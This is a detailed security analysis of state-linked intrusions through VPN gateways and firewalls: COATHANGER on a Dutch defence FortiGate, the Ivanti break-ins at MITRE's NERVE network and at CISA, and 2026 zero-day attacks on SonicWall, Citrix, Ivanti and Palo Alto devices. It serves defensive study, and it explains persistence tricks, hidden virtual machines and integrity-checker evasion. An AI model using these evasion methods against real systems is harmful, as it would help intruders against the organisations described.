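JAXA has not disclosed whether the intruders were the same people, attacked the same make of device or used passwords stolen in 2023. Faster updating might have prevented the first break-in, but it could not have prevented all the later ones, because some used zero-days. JAXA detected the 2024 intrusions while strengthening its monitoring, and says that this time it did so before losing any information. In July 2024 it was still working on permanent measures, which included closer monitoring of the whole network and better methods of remote access.

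## The FortiGate intrusion at a Dutch defence research network

In February 2024 the Dutch government announced that Chinese state hackers had broken into a research network at its Ministry of Defence in 2023. It named the device, a FortiGate firewall, and the flaw, CVE-2022-42475, whereas KAERI and JAXA never named the makers of their VPN devices. The Dutch also published a technical report on the malware, which they called COATHANGER.

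### A network with fewer than 50 users

*Ministry of Defence of the Netherlands uncovers COATHANGER* (2024), a report by the country's military intelligence service, the MIVD, and its civilian counterpart, the AIVD, describes a network with fewer than 50 users. The Ministry of Defence used the network for unclassified research and development and for projects with two outside research institutes. The authorities notified both institutes of the break-in, according to Security Affairs.

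Unclassified work can still interest a foreign government, because it may reveal what a ministry hopes to develop and who is helping it.

### The flaw and its dates

CVE-2022-42475 is a flaw in sslvpnd, the program that handles VPN connections on a FortiGate. Like the later Fortinet flaw CVE-2024-21762, it let an attacker send a crafted request that overran the memory reserved for it and made the firewall run commands. According to Fortinet's *Heap-based buffer overflow in sslvpnd*, the attacker could do this remotely and without logging in. Fortinet told owners to search their logs for repeated sslvpnd crashes, a possible sign of an attack.

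Mandiant dated the first attacks to October 2022, when intruders exploited the flaw against a European government organisation and an IT services company in Africa, SecurityWeek reported. Fortinet warned customers privately on 7 December and the public on 12 December, according to HKCERT, and announced emergency patches that month. On 13 December CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which sets patching deadlines for US civilian agencies. The deadline for this flaw was 3 January 2023, according to the copy of the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE. It didn't bind a Dutch ministry, but it is a fair guide to how quickly a government body should have acted.

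The MIVD and AIVD date the intrusion at the ministry to 2023, and Computing's *Dutch NCSC warns of ongoing Chinese FortiGate attacks* puts it in November of that year. If the intruders first exploited the flaw in 2023, a fix was already available, and the firewall had gone without it for between a few weeks and 11 months.

The sources do not establish that this is what happened. The group knew of the flaw at least two months before Fortinet disclosed it, and it often returned to a device long after first getting in. It could have entered the ministry's firewall in the autumn of 2022 and installed COATHANGER the following year. MITRE ATT&CK's *COATHANGER* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' tools, dates the malware's first use to 2023, which is consistent with either sequence. The published accounts do not give the dates needed to settle the question, which are when the ministry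 installed the update and when the intruders first appeared on the device.

### How COATHANGER stayed on the firewall

Once the intruders controlled the firewall, they downloaded COATHANGER from another machine, according to Techzine. COATHANGER is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate a device from a distance. Intruders could also install it after exploiting FortiGate flaws other than CVE-2022-42475, including undiscovered ones. Its name comes from a phrase it uses to encrypt its settings, "She took his coat and hung it up". Vulners traces the phrase to a short story by Roald Dahl.

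Administrators normally inspect a FortiGate by typing commands into its command line. These commands use standard functions such as "opendir" and "stat" to list directories and look up file details. COATHANGER replaced those functions in any program that it forced to load an extra file, preload.so, as CyberMaterial's *COATHANGER* explains. The replacements could leave the malware's files out of the results, so an administrator who typed a genuine command could receive an incomplete answer and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

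The infected firewall periodically made an encrypted connection to a server the intruders controlled, which gave them a command line on the device. Rules against incoming traffic would not have blocked it, because the firewall itself opened the connection.

A restart clears running programs from a device's memory. COATHANGER placed a backup copy of itself in the process that restarts the FortiGate, so it ran again afterwards. It also survived firmware upgrades, which replace the device's operating software. The same technique may explain this, since an upgrade normally ends with a restart.

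Other intruders have found different ways to stay on an appliance. Schneier's *Another Malware with Persistence* describes malware that Mandiant found on SonicWall remote-access appliances and linked to suspected Chinese attackers. The malware checked for a firmware upgrade every ten seconds and, when one arrived, unpacked the file to carry itself over into the new version. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research team, analysed FIRESTARTER, a program that saved a copy of itself whenever a firewall shut down normally. Pulling out the power cable removed it because it had no chance to save the copy.

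An administrator who checked only the version number of an infected FortiGate would therefore have found nothing wrong. The Dutch authorities had found COATHANGER on other victims' networks before the incident at the ministry, according to Vumetric's *Chinese Coathanger malware hung out to dry by Dutch defense department* (2024).

### What the intruders took, and what segmentation did

The intruders explored the research network and copied a list of user accounts from its Active Directory server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Spies Hack Dutch Networks With Novel Coathanger Malware* quotes this finding and comments that the defenders appeared to have foiled the plot, which overstates their success because the intruders left with the list. A list of accounts is less useful than the passwords, but attackers can use the names for password guessing and phishing. The ministry used the network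 partly for joint projects, so the list may also have revealed which outsiders were working with it.

The services say the harm was limited because the ministry had already separated this network from its wider ones. The Record's *Dutch intelligence finds Chinese hackers spying on secret Defence Ministry network* quotes the MIVD as saying that the system was "self-contained" and that the intrusion therefore did not damage the main defence network.

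This is plausible because the only theft the services describe is of the account list, which came from the research network itself. At JAXA, by contrast, intruders who entered through a VPN device then reached the agency's cloud service and its partners' documents.

But the public evidence does not show how much segmentation limited the harm. The published accounts do not describe the barrier between the networks or establish whether the intruders tried to cross it, so it may not have been tested. Mapping a network and copying its account list are usually early steps, so the defenders may have limited the harm by finding the intruders in time. The MIVD is also part of the ministry whose precautions it praised, although the ministry did choose to publish the details of its own break-in.

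Even if segmentation worked as the services say, it protected only the rest of the ministry. It did not separate the intruders from whatever the 50 or so users kept on the research network. The ministry could accept this risk because the work was unclassified.

At a research institute, by contrast, the office network may hold payroll and correspondence, while the research network holds the designs, measurements or model weights that a spy would want. Separating the two would keep an intruder in the research network away from the payroll. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, also had a separate research network, which intruders entered in 2024. Protecting the research itself requires further barriers inside the research network, such as a storage zone that an ordinary account cannot open over the VPN.

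### At least 20,000 firewalls

The break-in at the ministry was part of a campaign that compromised at least 20,000 FortiGate devices. The group got into 14,000 of them in the two months before Fortinet disclosed the flaw, or about 230 a day, far too many for people to have picked them one by one. The targets included dozens of Western governments and diplomatic institutions and many defence companies. The MIVD learned the scale of the campaign after the February report, and the Dutch NCSC published the figures in June 2024.

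Fortinet's early statements had suggested a much smaller campaign. In December 2022 it said it was aware of "an instance" of exploitation. In January 2023 it described the attacker as "highly targeted", with hints of a preference for governments, as The Record reported. The Fortinet and Dutch accounts can both be correct, because Fortinet was studying custom malware, which the intruders may have reserved for a few victims, while the Dutch were counting every device the group had entered.

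The Dutch dates fit Mandiant's, since two months before the disclosure is mid-October 2022 and Mandiant saw the first attacks that month. The intruders in Mandiant's cases used a different backdoor, BOLDMOVE, so more than one group may have known about the flaw while it was still a zero-day.

The Dutch services infer from these findings that the group first breaks into any vulnerable devices a scan finds, then chooses which owners to pursue. In February the services had put this cautiously, writing that the intruders "likely" used COATHANGER for "select victims". Techzine suggests that the group limited its use of COATHANGER because wide use would make discovery more likely.

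The NCSC did not know how many of the devices had reached the second stage. The NCSC and the intelligence services thought the group could probably have gone further, for example by stealing data, at potentially hundreds of victims. Even 1,000 victims with one device each would account for only 5% of the devices.

### What this means for a small laboratory

A scan identifies a FortiGate by how it responds on the internet, whatever its owner's size or reputation, so being little known does not protect a small laboratory in the first stage. Obscurity might help in the second stage, when somebody decides which owners are worth more effort. By then, however, the intruder already controls the laboratory's firewall and may be able to find out who works there, what they keep and which larger organisations they work with. Even a laboratory of little interest in itself could be useful as a way to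 reach a partner. The intruders thought it worth installing COATHANGER on the Dutch ministry's network, even though it had fewer than 50 users.

A laboratory might also be of no interest to intruders when they first enter its firewall, but win a defence contract or begin a sensitive project the following year. A laboratory that ran a vulnerable FortiGate in autumn 2022 therefore can't take a long quiet period as proof that nobody got in. The NCSC advises organisations to "assume breach", which means planning as if an intruder has already entered or soon will. This includes segmentation, monitoring, an incident response plan, and keeping the records that investigators would need. In June 2024 the Dutch agencies thought it possible that the group still had access to a significant number of victims, and warned that infections were hard to find even with the published report.

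Cybernews' *Dutch intelligence agencies sound alarm over growing Chinese threat to edge devices* reports that, in an October 2026 advisory, the MIVD and AIVD said victims often could not supply the necessary logs. Some had kept no logs, some had deleted them after a short time, and others had stored them only on the edge device, where an intruder could alter or erase them. The services recommend central logging, which even a small laboratory can do by sending the firewall's logs to another machine. An intruder on the firewall could still stop or falsify new entries, but would have to break into the second machine to delete the copies already sent.

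### The attribution and China's response

The MIVD and AIVD attributed the intrusion with "high confidence" to a state-sponsored actor from China. It was the first time the Netherlands had publicly blamed China for cyber espionage, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese embassy in Netherlands says China would never allow cyberattacks* (2024). The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, said attributing such espionage was important and would make other countries more resilient to it.

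The published description of COATHANGER helps other investigators recognise the malware, but its presence does not establish who used it. Fortinet had found one further clue, a related Windows program compiled on a computer set to UTC+8. China uses that time zone, but so do Singapore and parts of Russia and Australia, and anyone can change that setting. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on the services' judgement.

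China's embassy in The Hague rejected the accusation the next day, 7 February 2024. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes its statement that China opposes "malicious speculations and groundless accusations" and cracks down on cyberattacks of every kind. The embassy also said China would not allow anyone to use Chinese infrastructure for such attacks. The quoted remarks do not address the evidence about the FortiGate or the malware.

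The two governments had a similar exchange in October 2026. In the advisory *Edge devices systematically targeted by Chinese cyber threat actors*, the Dutch services predicted a strong rise in Chinese attacks through edge devices over the coming years. The attackers study Western equipment in detail and sometimes have its secret source code, which lets them look for flaws without the manufacturer's knowledge, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Veiligheidsdiensten AIVD en MIVD verwachten meer Chinese cyberaanvallen*. AI also helps them find and exploit flaws faster. If the services are right, owners should expect more attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. The Chinese embassy replied that the advisory was full of untruths and damaged China's image, and that China was itself one of the main victims of cyberattacks, as Nieuws.nl's *China protesteert tegen Nederlandse waarschuwingen over hack* reported.

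## The Ivanti intrusion at MITRE's research network

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, runs research centres that the US government funds. On 19 April 2024, MITRE (2024) disclosed that a foreign state's hackers had broken into its Networked Experimentation, Research, and Virtualization Environment (NERVE), an unclassified network that provides storage and computing for joint research and prototyping. MITRE had gone 15 years without a major incident, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED*.

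The intruders entered through an Ivanti Connect Secure (formerly Pulse Secure) VPN gateway by combining two flaws, CVE-2023-46805 and CVE-2024-21887. The second flaw let an attacker logged in as an administrator run commands on the gateway, according to CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024). The first let an outsider bypass the login check. SecurityWeek's *Volexity Catches Chinese Hackers Exploiting Ivanti VPN Zero-Days* reports that the combination worked even on fully patched gateways.

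### From the first break-in to discovery

MITRE initially dated the attack to early January 2024, then found evidence from 31 December 2023. Most of the dates below come from SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack*, which reports the second of MITRE's three technical posts, and from the third post, Crumpton and Clancy's *Infiltrating Defenses* (2024). The first date below is Volexity's estimate, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Ivanti Zero-Days Actively Exploited in the Wild*.

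| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2023 | Earliest likely exploitation of the two flaws anywhere |
| 31 December | Intruders exploit both flaws and enter NERVE |
| 4 January 2024 | They survey the network and log in to several accounts |
| 5 January | They take control of the VMware software that runs NERVE's virtual machines |
| 7 January | They install a backdoor and a web shell in the VMware layer |
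| 10 January | Volexity and Ivanti disclose the flaws, and Ivanti offers a stopgap |
| 11 January | The intruders plant another web shell and prepare to copy data |
| 19 January | They copy data out of NERVE |
| 31 January | Ivanti releases the first patches |
| Mid-February to mid-March | The intruders try to reach other systems and fail |
| April | MITRE notices suspicious activity and takes NERVE offline |
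| 19 April | MITRE announces the break-in |

SecurityWeek gives the month of discovery, April, but not the day. The intruders therefore went unnoticed for between 92 days, if MITRE found them on 1 April, and 110 days, if it found them on the day of the announcement. They had copied data out by the 19th day, at least 73 days before MITRE noticed them.

MITRE's announcement does not include the date MITRE secured its own gateway. Ivanti published its temporary fix, again a configuration file, on 10 January, so MITRE probably could not have installed it before then.

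### How the intruders got past the second login factor

NERVE required multi-factor authentication, but the intruders bypassed it by hijacking sessions that legitimate users had already opened. The gateway checked the second factor only at login. Crumpton and Clancy report that the intruders used hijacked VPN sessions to move into the VMware environment.

The attackers also used stolen credentials to open remote-desktop sessions, where they looked through users' bookmarks and shared files to learn how the network was laid out. A researcher's bookmarks often include the addresses of internal tools and login pages.

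The intruders had the administrator's account they needed to control the VMware layer. Crumpton and Clancy do not explain how the intruders got it. It may have come from the gateway, which could hold a domain administrator's password if someone had saved one there during setup. In laboratory tests on the same product, CISA also recovered the passwords of staff who had open sessions and, from backup files on the device, those of people who had logged in earlier.

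### Control of the virtual machines

A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. One physical server can run dozens of them, each with its own operating system and files. A program called a hypervisor divides the server's memory and processors among them. VMware's hypervisor is ESXi, and administrators usually manage a group of ESXi servers from a central console called vCenter.

An administrator of the hypervisor layer can create, stop or delete virtual machines and can generally copy their disks without logging in to them. Passwords and security software inside a virtual machine offer little protection against someone with that control, so a single administrator's account gave the intruders access to much of NERVE.

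The intruders then created their own virtual machines. Administrators normally do this through vCenter, which adds each machine to the inventory. The intruders instead used a built-in VMware service account to work directly on the hypervisor and started their machines without registering them. The machines ran normally but did not appear in vCenter, the hypervisor's web page or some of its command-line tools.

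These hidden machines contained the BRICKSTORM backdoor. Each had two network connections, one to the internet and one to the part of NERVE that administrators used. The intruders also altered a start-up script on the hypervisor so that the machines would run again after a restart. MITRE's security software probably could not have raised an alarm from inside these machines, because nobody at MITRE knew they existed.

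Defenders can still find such machines by comparing the inventory with a list of what the hypervisor is running. Crumpton and Clancy published a script that does this, along with a similar one from the security firm CrowdStrike.

### What the intruders reached

MITRE's investigators found no indication that the intruders had affected the company's main business network or its partners' systems. This is better evidence for segmentation than the Dutch case, because the intruders at MITRE are known to have spent about a month trying to go further, without success. However, SecurityWeek does not identify the systems they tried to reach or what stopped them, so other defences may have helped.

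Segmentation hindered the intruders much less inside NERVE. They went from the gateway to control of the virtual machines in five days, which suggests that few barriers separated remote users from the systems administrators use to run the network.

The public does not know what data the intruders took. In April MITRE was still working out what information was involved, and its later statement closing the internal investigation does not describe the stolen files. Access to the hypervisor makes the loss harder to measure, because an intruder can copy a virtual machine's disk without leaving a trace in that machine's own logs.

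The closing statement blamed a Chinese state adversary. MITRE had found technical traces that overlapped with those of UNC5221, an espionage group that Mandiant links to China. According to The Hacker News (2024), Mandiant attributes one of these traces to the group, a web shell the intruders planted on the gateway when they first broke in.

### Did MITRE follow the advice?

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said the company had taken every action recommended by Ivanti and the US government, but that these were "clearly not enough". Security Affairs reports that MITRE had updated and strengthened its Ivanti system but overlooked the intruders' move into its VMware systems.

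The claim is believable for January, when the official advice was mostly about the gateway. On 19 January CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to install Ivanti's stopgap by 22 January and then run the company's integrity checker. They had to search the rest of their networks only if they found signs of a break-in. CISA acknowledged that the stopgap would not undo an earlier compromise, and the checker missed some compromised gateways. An owner could therefore follow the instructions, get a clean result and have no particular reason to examine the virtual machines.

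On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* made the advice much stricter. It required agencies to keep hunting for intruders on any system recently connected to an Ivanti gateway, and to assume that attackers had compromised the associated domain accounts. Yet the intruders stayed in NERVE for at least another two months. If MITRE also followed this advice, its search either did not extend to the VMware layer or relied on an inventory that omitted the hidden machines. Clancy's statement does not describe the search, so outsiders can't tell whether the advice was inadequate or MITRE applied it too narrowly.

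### What faster patching could have changed

Patching faster would not have kept these intruders out, because Ivanti released the first patches 31 days after the break-in and 12 days after the theft. Ivanti had originally expected to have full fixes no earlier than 22 January, which would also have been after the theft.

The stopgap also came too late to prevent the break-in. By 10 January the intruders had controlled the VMware layer for five days. Ivanti may have had the stopgap ready by 7 January, the date in its file name, but releasing it then would still have been two days too late.

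Installing Ivanti's stopgap quickly might have hindered the intruders, who were still planting web shells. On 19 January they used one called BUSHWALK to help copy the data out. According to CISA's advisory of 29 February, attackers elsewhere planted BUSHWALK by bypassing the stopgap. The intruders at MITRE may likewise have bypassed a stopgap installed before the theft, or they may have planted BUSHWALK on an unprotected gateway. Either way, the hidden machines gave them a separate connection to the internet that no change to the gateway would have closed.

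MITRE's best chance to prevent the theft was in the nine days after the disclosure. To do so, it would have had to assume that an intruder was already inside, search the VMware layer and cut off the hidden machines. Few organisations would have done this so quickly without direct evidence of a break-in.

Earlier disclosure might have helped more, since Volexity first noticed the campaign in early December, weeks before the break-in at NERVE. But investigators need time to trace suspicious activity to a particular flaw, and announcing the flaws before Ivanti had a stopgap would have alerted other attackers.

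Installing the stopgap quickly mattered more for organisations that had not yet been attacked. *Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes mass attempts by a small number of groups linked to China to exploit the gateways after 10 January. According to Clancy, attackers compromised more than 1,700 organisations that January. The stopgap could have helped those first attacked after the disclosure, at least until attackers learned to bypass it.

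### The break-in at CISA

An intruder compromised an Ivanti gateway at CISA, which was directing the federal response, and had access from 23 to 26 January 2024. The access began the day after CISA's deadline for other agencies to install the stopgap, when there was still no patch. In its letter to those affected, CISA (2024) does not mention whether it had met the deadline itself.

The gateway served the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants had used to send the government their security plans, lists of hazardous chemicals and personal details of people who needed vetting for terrorist links. The intruder planted a web shell and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January, took the system offline and isolated the application from the rest of its network.

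CISA found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the gateway or copied any data. The files were encrypted and the intruder did not have access to the keys, but CISA could not rule out that someone had viewed the information. It notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that the number of people potentially affected was large enough to make this a "major incident" under federal law. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it vetted, so it had to ask the chemical companies to notify them.

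The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise* first made the break-in public. CISA confirmed that two systems were affected but declined to name them at the time. An unnamed source identified the second as the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, which holds information about how parts of the country's infrastructure depend on one another.

MITRE and CISA are among the best-informed organisations in this field, but neither could keep out intruders who exploited a flaw that had no patch. CISA found its intruder within three days, while MITRE took at least three months. The cases are not perfectly comparable, since the intruder at CISA may have had less time or less interest in going further. But early detection and encryption with well-protected keys probably helped CISA more than its knowledge of the flaws did.

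### The order to disconnect

On 31 January, five days after discovering its own break-in, CISA ordered every federal civilian agency to disconnect all Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure devices by 11.59 pm on 2 February. Policy Secure is a related product that controls which devices may join a network. Unlike the 2021 directive on Pulse Secure gateways, this order applied regardless of the integrity checker's results, because attackers had learned to evade both the checker and the stopgap. Officials told The Record that around 15 agencies used the products.

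An agency could reconnect a device after restoring its factory settings, rebuilding it with updated software and replacing the certificates, keys and passwords stored on it. By 1 March agencies also had to reset the passwords of associated domain accounts twice and cancel the tokens that kept people logged in to cloud services.

On 8 February Ivanti reported another flaw, CVE-2024-22024, and replaced the patches it had released a week earlier. Agencies that had already reconnected an affected device had until 12 February to update it again.

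An intruder's access might survive the factory reset, so an agency that followed the whole procedure could still have been running a compromised gateway. Only leaving the device disconnected avoided that risk, but staff would then have needed another way to work remotely.

### The defences MITRE recommended

Clancy made four general recommendations after the break-in. Manufacturers should make products secure by design, so that customers do not have to fix weak default settings. Buyers should use software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. Organisations should adopt "zero trust", meaning that being inside the network does not by itself give anyone access to its systems, and should divide their networks into much smaller segments. They should also practise adversary engagement, which can include setting up decoys to expose intruders and waste their time.

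The third recommendation fits the events at NERVE best. If the VMware controls had been reachable only from a few dedicated machines, an intruder could not have reached them with a hijacked VPN session alone. CISA's advice to keep privileged accounts off the VPN would also have helped, but only in combination with this restriction. Without it, an intruder could still enter through an ordinary user's session and then log in to VMware with a stolen administrator's password.

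A list of the product's components would probably have helped little. Owners use such a list to check whether a product contains a part with a reported flaw, but nobody had publicly reported the two Ivanti flaws when the intruders entered NERVE. Decoys might have exposed the intruders during their month of failed attempts to move further, if they had tried to access one.

For VMware, Crumpton and Clancy also advise administrators to watch for remote logins on hypervisors at unusual times and to check start-up scripts for changes. After consulting VMware's security team, they recommend secure boot as the most effective way to stop hidden machines from coming back after a restart. Secure boot checks the integrity of the software that loads when a server starts. It would not have stopped the intruders from creating the hidden machines or from copying data in the 19 days after they broke in.

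## Attacks on SonicWall, Citrix, Ivanti and Palo Alto appliances in 2026

Between June and October 2026, intruders took over gateways and firewalls made by SonicWall, Citrix, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The attacks on SonicWall, Citrix and Ivanti devices began 10 to 24 days before the manufacturer released a fix.

Citrix, Ivanti and Palo Alto have confirmed attacks on their products, and two security firms independently saw attacks on SonicWall's. The attackers' identities are much less certain. Most of the evidence about them comes from companies that sell investigations or security software.

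| Appliance | First known exploitation | Disclosure and fix | Known victims | Investigators' view of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonicWall SMA 1000 | 22 June | Fix on 14 July | One unnamed organisation with two gateways, and others whose number is not public | A previously unknown group; no state named |
| Citrix NetScaler | 3 September or earlier | 27 September | Dozens of organisations, including government and education bodies | Suspected state-sponsored groups; no country named |
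| Ivanti Connect Secure | 1 or 3 October | Partial fix on 13 October, full fix by 2 November | One confirmed by Volexity; "a limited number" according to Ivanti | Unknown; criminal rather than espionage, with low confidence |
| Palo Alto firewalls | 23 October | Underlying flaws public on 21 October; date of the first firewall patch unclear | 24 firewalls and one management server | Linked to China by the firm Dream; no group named |

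### SonicWall SMA 1000

SonicWall's SMA 1000 gateways provide remote access for medium-sized and large organisations, including government agencies. In July, Volexity examined two of them at one organisation and found that an intruder had been planting files there since 22 June. SonicWall released its fix 22 days after the planting began, according to TechCentral.ie's *Researchers trace SonicWall SMA1000 exploitation to late June* (2026).

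The intruder combined two flaws. CVE-2026-15409 let an outsider open a tunnel to programs meant to accept connections only from the gateway itself. Help Net Security's *SonicWall SMA zero-days were exploited weeks before disclosure* (2026) explains that one of these programs was a database whose built-in username and password were both "admin". The intruder used the database to run a script that read the gateway's hardware ID, from which the password for the gateway's control service was derived. CVE-2026-15410, a flaw in the control service, then gave the intruder root access, meaning full control of the operating system.

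On the first gateway, the intruder hid a web shell and a program for relaying traffic inside a legitimate SonicWall process, and altered a start-up script so that both would return after a restart. On the second, the intruder recorded unencrypted LDAP traffic to extract usernames and passwords, according to The Hacker News (2026). Volexity found less evidence on the second gateway because it had restarted on 2 July, erasing anything the intruder had kept only in memory.

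Volexity thought the intruder, which it labelled UTA0533, had been "less successful" at reaching other systems. It did not link the group to a country.

Rapid7, another security firm, had also seen targeted attacks on these gateways before SonicWall disclosed the flaws. Its director of vulnerability intelligence, Douglas McKee, told The Hacker News that the strong overlap between the two firms' cases indicated a single actor or a coordinated group. With both firms reporting them, the zero-day attacks are well established, but the reports don't identify a sponsor. McKee added that a ransomware gang, INC Ransomware, had since become the main group exploiting the two flaws, so later break-ins through them are more likely to be extortion than espionage.

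### Citrix NetScaler

NetScaler appliances distribute traffic among servers and give staff remote access. On 7 September, CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026) urged owners to patch the flaw CVE-2026-19490. Owners who did so at once were still exposed to a different flaw, CVE-2026-88772, which intruders had been exploiting for at least four days.

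CVE-2026-88772 is a flaw in Citrix NetScaler's code for handling DTLS, a protocol for encrypting traffic. Malformed opening messages made the appliance overrun the memory reserved for them, which crashed one component and let the intruder run code as root. The attack requires DTLS, which is enabled by default on NetScaler's VPN servers, according to Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026).

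SC Media dates the first known attacks to 3 September, 24 days before Citrix disclosed the flaw and released a fix. The attacks may have begun earlier, as Jones (2026) wrote in *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* on 30 September that they went back more than a month.

Mandiant and its parent company, Google, published *Defending Against Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Appliances* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) on 29 September. The intruders had changed the appliance's web server settings so that it would run files with harmless-looking extensions. They then installed a web shell called WHIPSHOT, disguised as a Linux software package. WHIPSHOT took commands hidden in the headers of web requests and replied with a fake "page not found" message. A second program, SLAPSHOT, carried their traffic into the internal network. In at least one case, the intruders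 moved to other machines and stole credentials.

Mandiant and Google knew of dozens of affected organisations in North America and Europe, including in government, education, finance and telecommunications. Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, attributed the first targeted attacks to "advanced and suspected state-sponsored threat actors" but did not name a country (Help Net Security, *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)*, 2026). Three days later, Whittaker wrote in *Assume compromise* (2026) that nobody yet knew who was responsible. Custom malware and weeks of undetected access are consistent with espionage, but a well-funded criminal group could manage both.

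Satnam Narang of Tenable estimated that about two-thirds of the NetScaler activity his company had studied over seven years involved advanced groups of the kind usually linked to states, and the rest involved ransomware. This makes Carmakal's suspicion more plausible but is not evidence about the September attacks.

#### From quiet attacks to mass exploitation

Governments issued the first warnings, before Citrix had commented publicly. Rumours spread on Reddit on Friday 25 September, apparently from IT suppliers whom the Dutch NCSC had alerted. The next day, security teams received urgent calls telling them to disconnect their servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts*. Without a patch, disconnecting was the owners' safest option, but it was disruptive. Some Dutch hospitals took their NetScaler systems offline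 and their patient portals went down, although no report establishes that intruders had entered the systems.

Citrix's update of 27 September also fixed CVE-2026-88771, a separate zero-day that worked on appliances with default settings. The security company watchTowr soon published a working demonstration of the attack, and sensors run by Lupovis, another security company, recorded attempts within minutes. By 29 September the security researcher Kevin Beaumont was tracking more than 100 victim organisations, according to Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026). This is one researcher's count, made after many different attackers had joined in, so it does not show how many victims the suspected state groups had.

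Estimates of how many NetScaler devices face the internet, whether or not attackers have broken into them, also vary. The scanning company Censys counted about 42,000 hosts, while the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation counted at least 21,000 devices.

Owners had trouble finding out whether their appliances had been breached. Citrix supplied a detection script, but Beaumont pointed out that it worked only if the appliance had not yet overwritten its logs from the time of the attack, and many probably had. CISA asked organisations that suspected a break-in to preserve evidence before updating, because the update could remove traces of the attack.

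In early October, attackers crashed some newly updated NetScaler appliances by exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-88779, as Help Net Security's *CISA flags new exploited NetScaler flaw as attackers crash appliances (CVE-2026-88779)* (2026) reported. Fixing it required another update, and it was unclear whether the flaw could also let attackers run code. A careful owner might therefore have updated NetScaler three times in about a month and still have had an intruder since early September.

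### Ivanti Connect Secure

In the first week of October, Volexity found an intruder on a fully patched Ivanti Connect Secure gateway, the same product through which intruders had entered MITRE's research network. Volexity dated the attack to 3 October, while Defused Cyber put the earliest confirmed case on 1 October, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (2026).

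The intruder combined three flaws to skip the login, write a file to the gateway and gain root access. On 13 October Ivanti released a fix for the first two as CVE-2026-104935. By 2 November it had also fixed the third and given two of the three flaws new CVE numbers, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026).

Ivanti had already found part of the problem in its own testing and fixed it in July, in version 25.1.3.0, but it was still adapting the fix for other supported versions when the attacks began. The victim was running 22.8R2.4, the newest release of an older version, so it had done what Ivanti asked but still lacked a fix that other customers had received about three months earlier. Attackers can sometimes find a flaw by comparing software before and after an update, so the July release may have helped them find this one, though nobody has established that it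 did.

#### Why the integrity checker found nothing

In earlier campaigns, intruders had to disguise the files they changed to get past Ivanti's integrity checker. This intruder, which Volexity called UTA0576, left no malware on the gateway and no altered files for the checker to detect. It repeated the whole attack for every command, changed Ivanti's code only in memory, restored the configuration data afterwards and deleted its traces from the logs.

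Volexity reconstructed the attack from a copy of the gateway's memory. As iTnews points out, Volexity sells the software it used, so it benefits when customers decide they need memory analysis. But CISA gave similar advice, according to Justin Moore of the security firm Arctic Wolf, quoted in SC Media's *CISA adds chained Ivanti Connect Secure bug to its exploited list*. Rapid7 recommended saving the memory and logs before restarting or resetting a gateway.

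The intruder used the gateway's directory account to search Active Directory for local administrator passwords and for BitLocker recovery keys, which unlock encrypted Windows disks. It also captured passwords from traffic passing through the gateway and tried common passwords on staff accounts. Volexity confirmed that the intruder stole credentials and directory data but could not determine whether the theft included any BitLocker keys, according to Clubic's *Des pirates exploitent trois failles dans les VPN Ivanti*.

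Volexity had high confidence that the intruder was preparing to move further into the network, but defenders interrupted the operation before its purpose became clear. Based on the type of victim, Volexity judged with low confidence that the motive was criminal rather than espionage, so the attack may not belong with the state intrusions. It still matters to government research networks because a spy could use the same method to enter a fully patched gateway without leaving traces that the usual check would find.

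Others tried to exploit the flaw soon after its disclosure. One company recorded 108 attempts against its honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. These attempts show interest in the flaw, but not that more organisations lost data.

### Palo Alto firewalls

Attackers had already exploited a serious zero-day in Palo Alto's firewalls, CVE-2026-0300, in April 2026. They used a firewall's service account to explore the directory behind it. According to Help Net Security's *State-sponsored hackers likely behind zero-day attacks on Palo Alto firewalls* (2026), the company believed a state was probably responsible but did not identify the targets.

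The October attack depended on flaws in widely used software built into the firewalls. Two of them, which researchers called PHP2Shell, were in PHP, the programming language that runs the firewalls' management pages. Someone leaked them before the planned release of patches, and they became public on 21 October. The attacker combined them with Fragnesia, a flaw in the Linux operating system that had been public since May, to gain root access without a password.

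Dream, a cyber defence company, recovered the attacker's tools, target lists and logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attacker first identified about 19,000 internet-facing Palo Alto firewalls, then selected 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran suitable versions of the software. A program attacked them five at a time, with a limit of 30 minutes each, so attacking all 240 would have taken at most 24 hours.

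The program took over 24 of the 240 firewalls on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of them, the attacker planted a web shell and did nothing more. On the other two, which belonged to what Dream called a "US government-affiliated environment", the attacker set up lasting access. From one of these, the attacker reached a 25th machine, the server that managed all of the organisation's firewalls and held their settings and credentials.

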